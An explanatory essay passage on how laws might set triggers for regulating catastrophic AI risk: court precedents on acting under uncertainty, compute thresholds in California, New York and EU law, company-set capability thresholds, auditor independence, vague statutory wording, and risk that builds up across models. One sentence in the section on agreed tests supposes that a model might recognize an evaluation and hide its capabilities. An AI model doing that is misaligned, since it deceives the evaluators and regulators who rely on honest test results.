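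An agency that relied on an aggregate probability of AI catastrophe might satisfy the first half of this test. Even the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, is above one in a thousand. The agency would struggle with the second half, because an aggregate estimate does not show how much a particular rule would reduce the danger. The Benzene decision interpreted a workplace safety statute, so a legislature could write a different test for AI. But both questions are sensible to ask about any costly rule.

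Narayanan and Kapoor similarly demand that governments explain the forecasts they act on, but on political grounds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that the explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens. They do not object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

Their standard is stricter than the Supreme Court's in one important way, because it rules out restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Stevens would let an agency rely on one body of reputable scientific opinion even if other scientists disagreed. Experts are divided in this way about AI catastrophe, so a regulator might be free to act under the Court's standard but not under the stricter one.

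Advocates of precaution reply that a government that waits for agreement may wait too long. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. The benzene case supports this worry. After the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit in 1980, the law allowed ten times as much benzene in workplace air until OSHA reintroduced the limit in 1987, this time with numerical risk estimates. Justice Thurgood Marshall had objected in his dissent that the 1980 decision made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

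Other judges have been more willing to let agencies act early. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol, although the evidence that exhaust fumes harmed people was still disputed. The court wrote, "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation." It added that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one. By that reasoning, a regulator could act on a much smaller chance of extinction than of a billion-dollar cyber attack.

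This is a good answer to anyone who demands firm numbers, but governments still have to give reasons. The officials who limited lead published their evidence, and the manufacturers attacked it in court. Governments also need some way to choose which dangers to guard against, since they don't prepare for alien invasions, to use Narayanan and Kapoor's example. Tests of existing AI models' capabilities provide evidence for that choice, even when nobody can convert the results into a probability of catastrophe.

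### Compute limits and efficient models

Training compute meets most of the requirements that an aggregate probability fails. Two engineers with the same training records should reach similar totals. A developer can usually predict before training whether a model will exceed the limit, and can challenge a regulator's arithmetic. However, the amount of compute used to train a model may be a poor guide to what the model can do.

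A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under California or New York law, however capable it is, so neither state requires its developer to publish a safety report before releasing it. A company that found a more efficient way to train a powerful model could lawfully release it without disclosing its risks.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's compute threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In a framework for federal law published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It added that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that legislators might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

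Lowering the limit only postpones the problem. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a dangerous model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. At that rate, cutting the legal limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would delay the problem by a little over two years. The lower limit would also cover many models that pose no unusual danger.

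California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The European system is more flexible because it allows corrections without a new law. The Commission can change the compute threshold itself, and can designate a model below it that is as capable as the largest ones. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so a developer can argue that its model does not pose one.

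### Who decides what a model can do

A capability threshold relates more directly to the danger, but someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company therefore sets the threshold, chooses the test and interprets the result. It can also change the threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

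The RAISE Act allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own framework, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement will not begin until January 2027. But a company can make its framework hard to break by writing it loosely.

Even an honest company may have trouble interpreting its threshold. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives "expert-level assistance", the phrase both states use, with a biological weapon. A critic could argue that AI had crossed the threshold because o3 outscored expert virologists on a written test. The company could reply that it had not, since AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial.

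These two could settle their dispute by agreeing on a test in advance, unlike forecasters who disagree about extinction. A legislature could name the test in the statute, but companies would then have a reason to train models to do well on it without making them safer. A model might also recognize the test and hide what it can do, so officials would need to replace the test regularly and keep some of its questions secret.

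Independent evaluators would help only if companies could not choose lenient ones. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, as requiring independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act stronger, partly because it sets standards for the evaluators.

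### Likelihoods hidden in words

Terms such as "material", "imminent" and "unacceptable" avoid a dispute over numbers by leaving the number to whoever applies them. A judge deciding whether a risk is material must still assess how likely the harm is and whether that is likely enough.

Changing one word in a trigger can change the law as much as changing a number would. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" means more likely than not, a 1% chance of disaster would not qualify. The amended law covers "foreseeable and material" risks, and many people would consider a 1% chance of mass death to be material. On that reading, legislators reduced the required likelihood at least fiftyfold without stating a probability.

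The words are also little help in comparing dangers of different sizes. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.01% chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is 1.2 for the first and 100 for the second. A judge who followed the reasoning in the lead case would probably call both risks material, but a judge who looked only at the likelihoods might dismiss the second.

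Courts can narrow such differences over time, because judges publish their reasons and later judges follow them. Courts have worked out the meaning of "reasonable" in negligence law this way over generations, but they had a great many accidents to draw on. Judges might have to settle the meaning of "material" for AI catastrophe in the first case that reaches them.

Vague wording in a trigger may even discourage companies from giving numbers. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An investigator can check a claim that the risk is 0.1% more easily than a claim that it is "low", so a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to say "low".

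### Using rough estimates to set a threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a smaller role for numerical estimates. A company would use the estimates to help work out which capabilities would create more risk than it accepts, then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities to decide what to do with a particular model. The paper also encourages regulators to explore this approach, because a government has more right than a company to decide how much risk the public should bear.

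For example, suppose a legislature will accept a model that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large epidemic. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed said their estimate of that chance would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a trial found that 25% of novices succeeded at laboratory tasks with AI and 5% without it. That is 0.4 points of added risk for 20 points of added success. If risk rises in proportion to success, 0.1 points of added risk corresponds to 5 points of added success. The law could then require stronger safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 5 percentage points in a standard trial.

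The rule still depends on a guess about how much laboratory success affects risk. The threshold should have been 50 points if the forecasters overestimated that effect by a factor of ten, and half a point if they underestimated it by as much. But the legislature would make the guess in public, once for all companies, and could revise it as the evidence improved. A developer would know the threshold in advance and could repeat the trial if it disputed the result. The regulator would not need to assemble a new panel of forecasters for every model.

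The test result has its own margin of error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, a trial needs about this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

That makes 860 people, compared with 153 in the eight-week trial of 2025. Few developers could run such a trial before every release. They would probably substitute a quick written test, but a good score on it may not mean that the model helps people in a laboratory.

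An aggregate probability can't easily be used to set a capability threshold, because no single ability corresponds to it. An official who learned that the chance of catastrophe from all causes was 5% would not know whether to set a threshold for biology, hacking or something else. To derive a threshold from a probability, regulators need an estimate for one kind of harm and a plausible link between that harm and something a tester can measure.

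Experts broadly support using several kinds of threshold together. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Oxford and GovAI in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that each type of threshold should have its own purpose, such as prompting closer scrutiny or pausing development. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They also thought that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

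The same experts saw weaknesses in every option. They said that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, companies may underestimate risks to stay below a limit, and current tests make capability thresholds hard to apply. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many levels there should be. Most wanted companies to disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but the experts could not agree on what else companies should have to do, which a legislature would need to decide when writing a trigger.

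The survey is weaker evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and Schuett and colleagues admit that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Schuett had also co-written the paper that proposed the division of labour. Some participants questioned whether thresholds suit advanced AI, although the survey did not ask about this directly.

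### Risks that no single model reveals

Thresholds for individual models can miss risk that builds up across many models. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, the most the invented rule allows. If each model helps a different set of attackers, the total increase is about one percentage point, ten times what the legislature accepted for one model. If the same attackers could have used any of the ten, the increase stays close to 0.1 points. Testing the models one at a time cannot show which case applies.

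An estimate of the total risk would at least include this build-up, as well as dangers that no test of a model can measure, such as a war between states racing for better AI. To learn whether risks from separate models are adding up, a regulator would have to study who uses the models and how well those users' targets are defended. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of AI safety incidents from January 2027. These summaries may give some early evidence, though in most cases only after someone has been hurt.
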